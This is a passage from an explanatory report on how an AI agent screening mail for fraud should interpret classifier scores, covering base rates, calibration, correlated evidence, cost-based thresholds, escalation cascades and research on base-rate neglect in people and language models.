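Not knowing the reference base rate therefore matters much more here than not knowing whether the classifier is overconfident by a factor of two. The 53% figure also describes the situation poorly, because neither version of the classifier implies a probability close to it. The agent should keep the two possibilities separate so that it can update their weights and later judge whether finding out more is worthwhile.

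Different agents can reasonably start with different weights. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a study of how people respond to AI advice, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) note that when a source's workings are unknown, Bayes' rule gives a unique answer only if one makes assumptions about them. But the tests described earlier showed more overconfidence than underconfidence, which favours slopes below 1. They also showed large differences between tasks, so the starting range should be wide.

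### The score itself changes the weights

The weights in the averages above already reflect the score. An agent that gave the possible versions of the classifier equal weight before it saw the score should change those weights afterwards, because some versions return 0.90 much more often than others.

Suppose every version gives a score of 0.90 to 9 of the 20 frauds in 1,000 messages. The versions then differ in how many honest messages get the same score:

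- The version calibrated at 50% gives 0.90 to 49 honest messages, 58 messages in all.
- The version calibrated at 2% gives 0.90 to one honest message, 10 in all.

A score of 0.90 is 5.8 times as likely from the version calibrated at 50% as from the version calibrated at 2%, so equal starting weights become 85% and 15%. The probability of fraud is then 18/68, or 26%, about half the earlier 53%. It would be only about 36% even if the version calibrated at 2% gave a score of 0.90 to all 20 frauds and two honest messages. In the original example, the agent would end up evenly divided between the two versions only if it started out 85% confident that the vendor had calibrated the classifier at 2%.

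The same effect is smaller for the slope. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the overconfident version gives 0.90 to 156 messages, 147 of them honest. If slopes of 1 and 0.5 start with equal weights, their weights become 27% and 73%, and the probability of fraud falls from 10.6% to 8.4%.

An agent can get the same results by averaging the likelihoods before it applies Bayes' rule. For the slope, 45% of frauds score 0.90 under both versions, while 5% or 15% of honest messages do, an average of 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4.5, which gives an 8.4% probability of fraud.

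### A check without labels

One high score says a little about the classifier, and the scores of a whole day's mail can say a lot. If the classifier is calibrated in this stream, at least 90% of the messages that score 0.90 or more are frauds. Since only 2% of all messages are frauds, the share that score 0.90 or more can't exceed

0.02 / 0.90 = 2.2%

If about 20 in 1,000 messages are fraudulent, a calibrated classifier would give a score of 0.90 or more to at most about 22 of the 1,000. If 58 score that high, calibration would require at least 52 frauds, but the stream contains only about 20. The agent can conclude, without investigating any messages, that it shouldn't read 0.90 as a 90% probability here. A batch of 100 messages can be enough to show this if six or more score at least 0.90, because a calibrated classifier would produce that result at most about 2.5% of the time, assuming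 the messages are unrelated.

An agent can also compare the classifier's average score with the base rate, since the two are equal when a classifier is calibrated. Jev would have failed this check on Deußer and colleagues' many-label questions.

Passing these checks doesn't show that a classifier is calibrated. If it gives 0.90 to 10 messages in 1,000, those could include nine frauds or none. The checks also depend on using the right base rate. An agent that sends the classifier only suspicious messages, 15% of which are frauds, should allow up to 16.7% of them to score 0.90 or more. A sudden excess of high scores may mean that fraud has risen above the 2% base rate, not that the classifier is wrong.

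### Learning from a few outcomes

The agent uses labelled outcomes to update the weights in the same way it uses scores. It multiplies each version's weight by the probability that version gave to what the investigation found.

Suppose the agent has weights of 85% for a reference base rate of 50% and 15% for one of 2%. The company investigates three other messages that scored 0.90 and finds one fraud. The first version expected 15.5% of such messages to be frauds and the second expected 90%, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is

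(0.155 × 0.845²) / (0.90 × 0.10²) ≈ 12

After three investigations, the weight on the first version has risen to almost 99%, which nearly settles the most important uncertainty about this classifier. The agent's probability for the current message is now 16.5%.

The slope takes much longer to learn. Suppose the company investigates 20 messages that scored 0.90 and finds three frauds. With a reference base rate of 50%, a slope of 1 predicts almost exactly three, and a slope of 0.5, which would mean the classifier is overconfident, predicts about one. These predictions are so close that the result favours the slope of 1 by only 3 to 1. If the agent gave the two slopes equal weight at the start, its probability of fraud for a message with that score would become 13%. Nine frauds in 60 messages would favour the slope of 1 by 28 to 1.

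The company should also investigate messages with different scores, because outcomes at a single score can't determine both the intercept and the slope. For example, an intercept of 0 with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1.10 with a slope of 0.5 both give 15.5% at a score of 0.90. The first pair gives 67% at 0.99 and 2.0% at 0.50, while the second gives 38% and 5.8%, so investigating some messages near 0.99 and some near 0.50 would distinguish them.

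Outcomes from other streams should get less weight. Recalibration carried over poorly between datasets in Liu and colleagues' test of guard models, so a vendor's results on public data should narrow the range of slopes only slightly.

A similar question arises in forensic science, where experts sometimes report a likelihood ratio and some scholars expect judges and jurors to accept it as their own. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions* (2024) argues instead that recipients have to interpret the expert's opinion for themselves, and that data from tests of the method help them do so. If a vendor reported likelihood ratios instead of probabilities, the agent would no longer need to know the reference base rate, but it would still need outcomes to learn whether the ratios were too large.

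### When two scores are not two pieces of evidence

An agent that doubts one classifier may use a second one. Suppose a second fraud classifier also returns 0.90, and the agent knows that each score alone has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49 by both ratios gives 81 to 49, or a probability of 62%. This is correct only if the two scores are independent both among frauds and among honest messages. Easwaran and colleagues make the same assumption when they multiply the opinions of several people.

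Two fraud classifiers will rarely meet this condition. They score the same text, their developers may have used some of the same training data, and an urgent but honest request is likely to score too high on both. The table shows how many messages out of 1,000 get a score of 0.90 from both classifiers. Each classifier alone gives that score to 9 fraudulent messages and 49 honest ones.

| How the classifiers are related | Frauds scored 0.90 by both | Honest messages scored 0.90 by both | Probability of fraud |
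|---|---|---|---|
| Independent among frauds and among honest messages | 4.05 | 2.45 | 62% |
| Both react strongly to urgent wording | 7 | 28 | 20% |
| Always return the same score | 9 | 49 | 15.5% |

In the middle row, an agent that assumed independence would estimate a 62% chance of fraud, when only 20% of such messages are frauds. The error comes mainly from the honest messages. The agent would expect two classifiers to make the same mistake on only two or three honest messages, but they make it on 28.

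Repeated calls to the same classifier are the extreme case of dependent scores, because the later calls add almost no information. An agent that multiplied three answers of 0.90 as if they were independent would still raise its probability to 94%.

The agent's own reading of the message is also a second opinion about the same text. Suppose the agent notices the urgent tone and judges that such a message is four times as likely to come from a fraudster. Combining this with the classifier's ratio of 9 gives a probability of 42%. But if the classifier's score was high because of the urgent tone, the agent has counted the tone twice. The supplier's letter in the earlier example is different because it wasn't part of the classifier's input. People may also double-count in this way. Kovach and colleagues report that in a 2023 study of radiologists who received AI advice, the radiologists' beliefs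 best fitted a model in which they ignored the dependence between the advice and their own reading of the X-ray.

Opinions can also become dependent after the experts have formed them. Easwaran and colleagues describe three people with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. If their evidence is independent, combining the three gives 0.9. But if the second and third have already updated on each other, both now report 0.69. Combining these reports with the first person's 0.8 gives 0.95, because the second and third people's original opinions are each counted twice. This can also happen in a chain of AI agents. If one agent writes "probably fraudulent" in its summary because of a classifier's score, and the next agent reads the summary and calls the classifier again, it receives the same evidence twice.

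With enough labelled cases, the company can fit a weight for each score:

log likelihood ratio = a + b₁ × (first score's log-odds) + b₂ × (second score's log-odds)

Logistic regression gives a second classifier little weight if its scores add little information to the first's. In the middle row of the table, the combined likelihood ratio is 12.25, so with a = 0 the two weights add up to 1.14 at that score, instead of the 2 expected if the classifiers were independent. The fit should include cases where the classifiers disagree, because you can't tell which deserves more weight from cases where they agree at one score.

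Without such labels, the agent can calculate the probability for total weights between 1 and 2, which here gives a range of 15.5% to 62%. When both classifiers read only the same text, it can favor values near the lower end. A second source that draws on different information, such as a call to the supplier on a number already on file, would justify a total weight much closer to 2.

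## From a probability to a decision to act, check or escalate

What the agent should do with a message depends on both the probability of fraud and the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing, blocking a genuine message costs the company 20 on average in delays and annoyed suppliers, and delivering a fraudulent one costs 80.

### The cost threshold

If p is the probability of fraud, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and delivering has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Blocking is cheaper when

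p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Here the threshold is 20 / (20 + 80) = 20%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 2,000 and 8,000 would give the same threshold.

The two readings of the 0.90 score therefore lead to opposite actions. If the probability of fraud is 15.5%, delivering the message costs 12.4 on average and blocking it costs 16.9, so the agent should deliver it. If the probability is 90%, delivering costs 72 on average and blocking costs 2, so it should block the message.

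A vendor's default cut-off depends on somebody else's costs and base rate. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only if false alarms and misses cost the same and the scores are accurate probabilities for the caller's own data. The cut-off of 0.7 in the sample code described earlier would suit a company that loses 2.3 times as much from a false alarm as from a miss. If the vendor calibrated its scores at a 50% fraud rate, a message that scores 0.70 in the mail room has only a 4.5% chance of being fraud. Blocking it would cost 19.1 on average, compared with 3.6 for delivering it. To apply its 20% threshold, the mail room would have to set the cut-off at about 0.925 for those raw scores, or at 0.20 for scores calibrated on its own mail.

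ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* makes the same point with a bank that decides on loans from predicted default probabilities. If the probabilities are calibrated, the bank can work out the best cut-off from its profits and losses alone, without data on who defaulted. If the probabilities are too high, the bank turns away profitable customers, and if they are too low, it lends to too many people who default.

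### Checking as a third option

The agent can also pass the message to a person, who might call the supplier. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off between making errors and declining to decide. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, every error has a loss of 1, every referral has a loss of r, and the agent should refer any case whose most likely answer has a probability below 1 − r.

With unequal costs, the agent compares three numbers. Suppose a check costs 5 and always finds the truth.

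| Probability of fraud | Cost of delivering | Cost of blocking | Cost of checking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 4.6 | 18.8 | 5 | Deliver |
| 15.5% | 12.4 | 16.9 | 5 | Check |
| 53% | 42.2 | 9.4 | 5 | Check |
| 90% | 72.0 | 2.0 | 5 | Block |

Checking has the lowest expected cost when the probability of fraud is between 6.25% and 75%. The range is centred below 50% because a missed fraud costs four times as much as a false alarm. If a check cost more than 16, it would never be worthwhile, because the better of the other two actions never has an expected cost above 16.

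When the reviewer can make mistakes, checking is the best choice over a narrower range of probabilities. If the reviewer misses 10% of frauds and blocks 2% of honest messages, checking is best only when the probability of fraud is between about 7.5% and 53%.

### What an answer is worth

Instead of checking the message, the agent could try to learn more about the classifier. The *value of information* is the expected saving from learning something before deciding, without subtracting the price of learning it. Suppose nobody is available to check messages. Suppose also that, after taking the score into account, the agent thinks reference base rates of 50% and 2% are equally likely. Its probability of fraud is then about 53%, so it should block the message, at an expected cost of 9.45.

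If the agent could ask the vendor first, it would do one of two things:

- If the answer is 50%, the probability of fraud is 15.5%. The agent delivers the message, at an expected cost of 12.4.
- If the answer is 2%, the probability is 90%. The agent blocks the message, at an expected cost of 2.

The average is 7.20, so the answer is worth up to 9.45 − 7.20 = 2.25 for this message. All of the saving comes from the first case, where the answer changes the action. The vendor has to answer only once, so an enquiry that takes 100 of staff time would break even after about 45 such messages.

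If the two base rates were equally likely before the agent saw the score, the score would shift their weights to 85% and 15%, as in the previous section. The agent would still block the message, but blocking would be more likely to be the wrong choice, and the answer would be worth 3.8.

A more precise probability is also worth nothing if it can't change the decision. Suppose the agent knows that the reference base rate is 50% but doesn't know whether the classifier overstates its evidence. The probability of fraud is either 15.5% or 5.8%. Both are below the 20% threshold, so the agent delivers the message either way and has no reason to find out which is right. If a miss cost 180 instead of 80, the threshold would be 10%, and the agent would deliver the message at 5.8% but not at 15.5%.

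A second classifier can be equally useless. In the earlier example of two classifiers that both react strongly to urgent wording, a second score of 0.90 raised the probability of fraud from 15.5% to only 20%, the threshold at which blocking and delivering have the same expected loss. A lower second score would favour delivery even more, so the second call has no value. If the two classifiers were independent, a second 0.90 would raise the probability to 62%, and the call would be worth about 4.7.

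The value of the vendor's answer also depends on what else the agent can do. If a person can check the message at a cost of 5, an agent that is unsure of the base rate can request the check instead of blocking the message at a cost of 9.45. Asking the vendor then saves only 1.5, mainly by letting the agent skip the check when the answer is 2%.

### A benchmark of when to rely and when to check

Language models often get these calculations wrong, even when they have all the numbers. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in 23 categories of joint work, such as resolving conflicting advice, delegating tasks and responding to alarms. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, test it, help it or do without it. The prompt states every probability and cost. Chu and Huang calculated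 which action has the lowest expected cost at each point by working through every branch of every scenario.

For example, in one scenario a model has three jobs to assign: a small one in domain X, one in domain Y and a large one in X. It can delegate each job to a partner or pay for a guaranteed backup. The partner has a 70% chance of being good in each domain, and succeeds 90% of the time if good and 30% if weak. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability in X. If the partner succeeded at the first job, delegating the last one has an expected loss of 3.18, which is less than the backup fee of 3.50. If the partner failed, the expected loss is 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. The result in Y should not affect the decision about the last job.

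In 74 of the scenarios, the model can pay to test one of two partners before work begins. Testing is a mistake in 32 of these and worthwhile in 42. The last column of the table covers 24 specialised scenarios that the models completed both with and without help, described below.

| Model | Optimal decisions | Scenarios with all three decisions optimal | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Fully optimal without → with exact probabilities (of 24) |
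|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 24 → 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 20 → 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 18 → 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 20 → 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 16 → 18 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 12 → 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 16 → 17 |

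Six of the seven models bought a total of 108 needless tests. Of these, 61 could not have reduced later losses, like the mail room's enquiry about overstated evidence. Others reduced expected later losses by less than their fee. In one scenario, a test with a fee of 0.30 reduced them by only 0.046, and every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

Some models also ignored information they could have gained from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action cost slightly more up front but showed how well a partner performed. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the immediate saving in 14 of them. In seven matched scenarios that offered a paid audit instead, it correctly bought the audit every time. An agent in the mail room faces a similar choice, because each message the company investigates also gives the agent an outcome that helps it interpret later scores.

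Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how the partner behaved. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its action in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 31. In one pair, the default contract was best after a partner's success, and a costlier performance contract was best after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both bought the performance contract after the success and a guaranteed one after the failure, so they adjusted in the right direction but bought too much protection each time.

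For the 24 specialised scenarios, the researchers supplied the exact posterior probabilities of the partner's possible states but no advice about what to do, and the results were mixed. At points with identical histories, GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five newly wrong. Qwen3.8 27B appears to have gained most, but mainly by giving more valid answers. Among the 39 decisions where its answers were valid both with and without the probabilities, two improved and none got worse.

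An agent that receives a correct probability of 15.5% may therefore still choose the wrong action. When the costs are known, ordinary code can compare the probability with the threshold. The benchmark is easier than the mail room in one respect, because an agent in the mail room would have to estimate the costs and probabilities itself. The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect formatting, since an unreadable answer ended the scenario and counted as an error. Each model attempted each scenario only once.

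### Accepting confident answers and escalating the rest

Developers who use typed decision models often apply a simpler rule. They accept the answer if its highest probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise pass the case to a stronger model or a person. Rafe and Das give a formula for the accuracy of such a cascade:

cascade accuracy = first model's accuracy + share escalated × gain on escalated cases

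Escalating a case to a second model improves expected accuracy by the second model's accuracy minus the first's on the escalated cases. If the first model is 90% accurate overall, and the second is 25 percentage points more accurate on the 20% of cases it receives, escalation adds 5 points (20% × 25) and the cascade is 95% accurate. The cascade can beat the second model alone only if the first model is more accurate than the second on the cases the first keeps.

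Calibration alone isn't enough for this, as the constant classifier showed earlier, because the confidence must also separate right answers from wrong ones. ICLR Blogposts adds that an overconfident model can separate them well, but its threshold must then be set using labelled cases.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to judge which of two answers was better and escalated uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per judgement. The first two rows below use a threshold of 0.9 that they fixed before the evaluation. For the last two, they chose thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 using 100 labelled pairs per task, then ran the cascade live on new pairs.

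| Task | Escalated | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mostly ordinary preferences | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, difficult correctness | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| PPE, new correctness pairs | 68% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new pairs | 89% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |

The cascade kept most of GPT-6's accuracy, but the savings shrank as the task got harder for Jev. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found the same pattern with a newer version of Jev and Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger judge. On LLMBar, which tests instruction following, the cascade was 90.7% accurate with 10% of cases escalated, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone. On JudgeBench, it had to escalate 60% of cases to reach 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. With Kev-4B, a weaker first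 model, the cascade had to escalate 80% of LLMBar cases to come within a percentage point of Opus.

The threshold is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues allowed a loss of up to two percentage points relative to GPT-6. When they picked the cheapest threshold that met this limit on a small labelled sample, the cascade exceeded the limit on other cases in 40% to 50% of simulated trials. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within the limit reduced this failure rate to about 5% with 96 labels. Choosing separate thresholds for the two benchmarks reduced it to 0.6%. In Subramanian's test on RewardBench 2, the threshold chosen for Jev escalated none of the test cases.

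Rafe and Das use a stricter procedure that tests 50 candidate thresholds on labelled cases. With at least 90% probability, the chosen threshold keeps the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same population as the labelled ones, so it may not hold if the mail changes.

### When confidence stops being informative

A classifier's confidence helps an agent decide when to escalate only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence. In Li and colleagues' comparisons of answers, 7.9% of Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. A carefully written fraud might mislead a classifier in a similar way. When Jev had to detect false claims in general responses without a reference text, its confidence averaged 0.91 but distinguished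 right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance.

Escalation also fails if the second judge makes the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three cheaper language models on essays, dialogues and other texts that people had rated. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. No cascade that escalated from Jev to these models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen on the test cases. Some of the shared errors may reflect rating conventions that the judges never saw.

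Calling the first model repeatedly adds little, as noted earlier. *JevCascade* (2026) reports that escalating the least confident cases to a larger model works better than asking the same model to choose from a shorter list. But on some datasets, choosing which cases to escalate by confidence did no better than choosing them at random. Offering the model a "defer" option is also unreliable. In *Lost in the Fallback* (2026), typed decision models often failed to use it correctly, even when the prompt gave the case's correct category.

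The evidence on agents is more limited. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), Jev chose an agent's tools and next steps, and a strong language model handled the rest. This reduced computation, but a cascade that started with a cheap language model remained competitive. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which wrong tool calls had an average confidence of 0.78, so an agent that acted on scores above 0.7 could have carried out many of them.

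A single confidence threshold also ignores the difference in cost between the two mistakes. Suppose the mail room set the threshold at 0.9 and used corrected probabilities. The agent would deliver a message with a 10% chance of fraud, at an expected cost of 8, although a check costs 5. It would escalate a message with an 80% chance of fraud, although blocking it has an expected cost of only 4. With raw scores, it would block the message scored 0.90, even if the true probability of fraud was 15.5%.

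The company also needs to know how many cases its reviewers will receive. Tang and Zheng cite a study of crash reports in which people had to review 0.8% of the flagged records to reach 90% precision overall, but up to 72% for some individual variables. If the mail room's classifier was calibrated at a 50% fraud rate, 58 of every 1,000 messages score 0.90. Checking all 58 costs 290 and catches nine frauds that would otherwise cost a total of 720. The other 11 frauds are among the remaining 942 messages, and checking all 942 would cost 4,710 to prevent losses of 880.

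## Base-rate neglect in people and in language models

All of these decisions depend on the 2% base rate, and people often give base rates too little weight. Psychologists have studied this *base-rate neglect* since the early 1970s, and researchers have recently tested language models on similar problems.

### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told volunteers that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 successful professionals. One group read that 30 of them were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and the other read the reverse. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful 45-year-old with no interest in politics who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

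Nobody needs to know how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering to check the answers. Each group's odds should be its prior odds times the same likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio cancels when the second group's odds are divided by the first's:

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44

If the first group gave Jack a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should have given him about 84%. Across the five descriptions, the estimates averaged 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. The difference was statistically significant, so the volunteers used the base rate, but far too little.

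The two groups understood the numbers, since they correctly answered 30% and 70% for a person chosen at random with no description. But when they read about Dick, whose description was written to reveal nothing about his profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups. An agent with the same habit would put the chance of fraud at 50% after a useless classifier returned 0.50, even if the agent knew that only 2% of messages were fraudulent.

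In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions based on short descriptions of schoolboys were right 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident in its answers but relied no more on the base rates, although people should rely more on base rates when the evidence is weaker.

The cab problem, also from Kahneman and Tversky, includes every number needed to calculate the answer. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says it was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds of Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17, or a probability of 41%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) found that the median answer was 80%,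 the same as the witness's accuracy, and that only about 10% of people came close to 41%. Changing the order of the facts or the share of Green cabs made little difference.

### Why people leave the base rate out

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people neglect base rates because they judge by resemblance, so Jack seems likely to be an engineer because he resembles one. Bar-Hillel objected that this can't explain the cab problem, where nobody has to judge a resemblance. She proposed that people rank facts by how relevant they seem and let the most relevant one dominate. Facts about the specific case seem more relevant than general statistics, and so do facts that suggest a cause.

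To test this, she changed the story but kept the numbers. In one version, a pumping station has two motors, and one of them has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time points to the other motor. The median answer was 40%, very close to correct, presumably because the base rate now suggested that the first motor was in poor condition. In another version, the victim only heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have, and the median was 48%. The journal version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), concludes that people combine the two kinds of information when both seem equally relevant.

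The explanation is plausible but doesn't predict answers reliably. Bar-Hillel tried five stories with the same structure as the motor problem, and the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%. In three of them, the most common answer was still 80%. She acknowledged that she had no theory of what makes a fact seem relevant.

Her subjects also combined evidence by averaging it. When one witness with 80% accuracy and another with 70% accuracy both said the cab was Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75%. If the witnesses are independent, the correct answer is 62%, and someone who ignored only the base rate would say 90%.

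### Doctors and natural frequencies

In the best-known medical version, 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites a 1982 report by Eddy in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%.

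Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that the form of the numbers causes much of the difficulty. They restated such problems in *natural frequencies*, counts of the kind a doctor might accumulate from experience. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Given such counts, people without statistical training used Bayesian reasoning for up to half of their answers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported a similar improvement among physicians, 8% of whom came near the correct answer to the mammography problem when given probabilities, compared with 46% when given frequencies.

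The calculation uses only two counts, the 8 true positives and the 95 false positives. A doctor who has counted cases as they came in can ignore the base rate, because the counts already reflect it. This doesn't work if a researcher chose how many people with and without the disease to include. In a study of 100 women with cancer and 100 without, about 90 would test positive, and 89% of those would have cancer. An agent that used this 89% for ordinary screening would make the same mistake as one that took a fraud score at face value when the score was calibrated on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest messages.

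Natural frequencies are also a convenient way to give an agent the mail room's figures. "Of 58 messages with this score, 9 were fraudulent" already includes the base rate, so the agent has no separate figure to forget or count twice. Even with natural frequencies, though, more than half of the physicians missed the correct answer.

### Is neglect overstated?

Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated base-rate neglect. He concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that how much depends on the task and how they picture it. For example, people use base rates more when they have learned them from experience than when they have read them as a statistic. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had similarly argued that the base rate in the engineers-and-lawyers problem matters only if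 people believe each description was drawn at random.

Koehler's other objection is that few real tasks fit the simple Bayesian calculation, partly because it is often unclear which base rate applies. In the cab problem, the city-wide share of Green cabs may be wrong for the street where the accident happened, and Bar-Hillel had noted that a figure for that part of town could reasonably replace it. The same difficulty arose in the mail room when the base rate was 2% for all messages but 15% for those the agent chose to send to the classifier.

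*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a published reply to Koehler's critique, found it persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. The mammography answers support that defence. An answer of 75% would be right only if about 26% of the women screened had cancer, so uncertainty about the exact base rate can't explain the physicians' estimates. Koehler's critique is a better argument against expecting the same amount of neglect in every task.

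### People who take advice from a skewed classifier

A classifier's advice can also reflect the wrong base rate because of its training cases. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues tested how people respond to such advice. They trained two models to diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever, one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on a sample in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. Then 46 people in the UK diagnosed 60 fictitious patients with each model, before and after seeing its advice. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe.

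Advice from the balanced model cut the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed model raised those odds by more than half. As the trials with the skewed model went on, participants also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice. They seem to have picked up the model's base rate even though the instructions contradicted it.

They also rejected much of the skewed model's good advice. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched 12% of the time with the skewed model, compared with 55% with the balanced one. When their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept it 75% of the time with the skewed model and 58% with the balanced one. Some participants may have noticed that the skewed model favoured dengue and stopped trusting it altogether. Discounting only its dengue diagnoses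 would have worked better.

The study was small, and the researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan. They also selected the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time. Koehler's objection applies here too. The balanced model's cases contained an even mix of diseases, so a participant who took the stated rarity of dengue seriously would have misdiagnosed many of them.

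### Language models learn rates better from examples

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2 and Mistral 7B. They told each model how often a coin lands heads, for example 20% of the time, and measured the probability it gave to "heads" as the next word. Models without instruction tuning mostly stayed at 60% to 80% regardless of the stated rate. Instruction-tuned versions came closer to the stated rate, mainly when it was 0% or 100%.

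Examples of flips had more influence. As few as three moved the predictions noticeably closer to the true rate, although 100 still didn't bring them all the way. The researchers also changed the coin's chance of heads from 75% to 25% halfway through a series of 100 flips. The models' predictions roughly followed a Bayesian rule that gradually forgets old evidence:

H ← γH + 1 after heads, or γH after tails

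T ← γT + 1 after tails, or γT after heads

predicted chance of heads = H / (H + T)

H and T start at values that represent the model's prior. With γ = 1, every flip counts equally, but values slightly below 1 fitted the models better. Like people in Koehler's review, these models rely more on rates shown through cases than on rates only stated in text. But the models were small and predicted the next flip without reasoning.

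Larger models of the same period did well on textbook problems. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on ten classic questions about beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Psychologists have published such questions for decades, so the models may have seen them in training.

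A general warning about bias may not help a model that gets base-rate problems wrong. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on judgement problems that covered base-rate neglect, anchoring and two other biases. Accuracy was 4.4 percentage points lower with prompts meant to reduce bias than with prompts that encouraged it. The result combines all four biases, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from base-rate problems.

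### When a model supplies its own numbers

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each person was the doctor, were told that one of them had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to the models' own numbers.

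Both models came close to the Bayesian answer, but this is weak evidence of how they weigh base rates. In at least 99% of sessions, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Given that estimate, the person who performed surgery must be the doctor whatever the prior, so a model that ignored its prior would also pass the test.

The order of the questions also mattered. Claude put the chance at 100% in all 210 sessions that began with the question about who performs surgery. When it gave its priors first, its median answer was 95%, which is inconsistent with an estimate that no nurses perform surgery. An agent that estimates a base rate and a likelihood could also get different answers depending on which it estimates first.

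The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a further test, in which the models judged the competence and morality of a person who had reasoned as they had. Both models condemned that person more strongly than people did in an earlier study. The problem involved a gender stereotype, so the models might not object in the same way to someone who used a fraud rate.

### Separating wrong beliefs from wrong actions

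In September 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues, in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models lose more by estimating probabilities badly or by acting badly on their estimates. They split each loss into two parts:

total loss = loss from the stated belief + loss from not acting on it

The total is the extra expected loss from the model's action compared with the best action. The first part is the extra expected loss from the action that the model's stated probability implies, and the second part is the rest.

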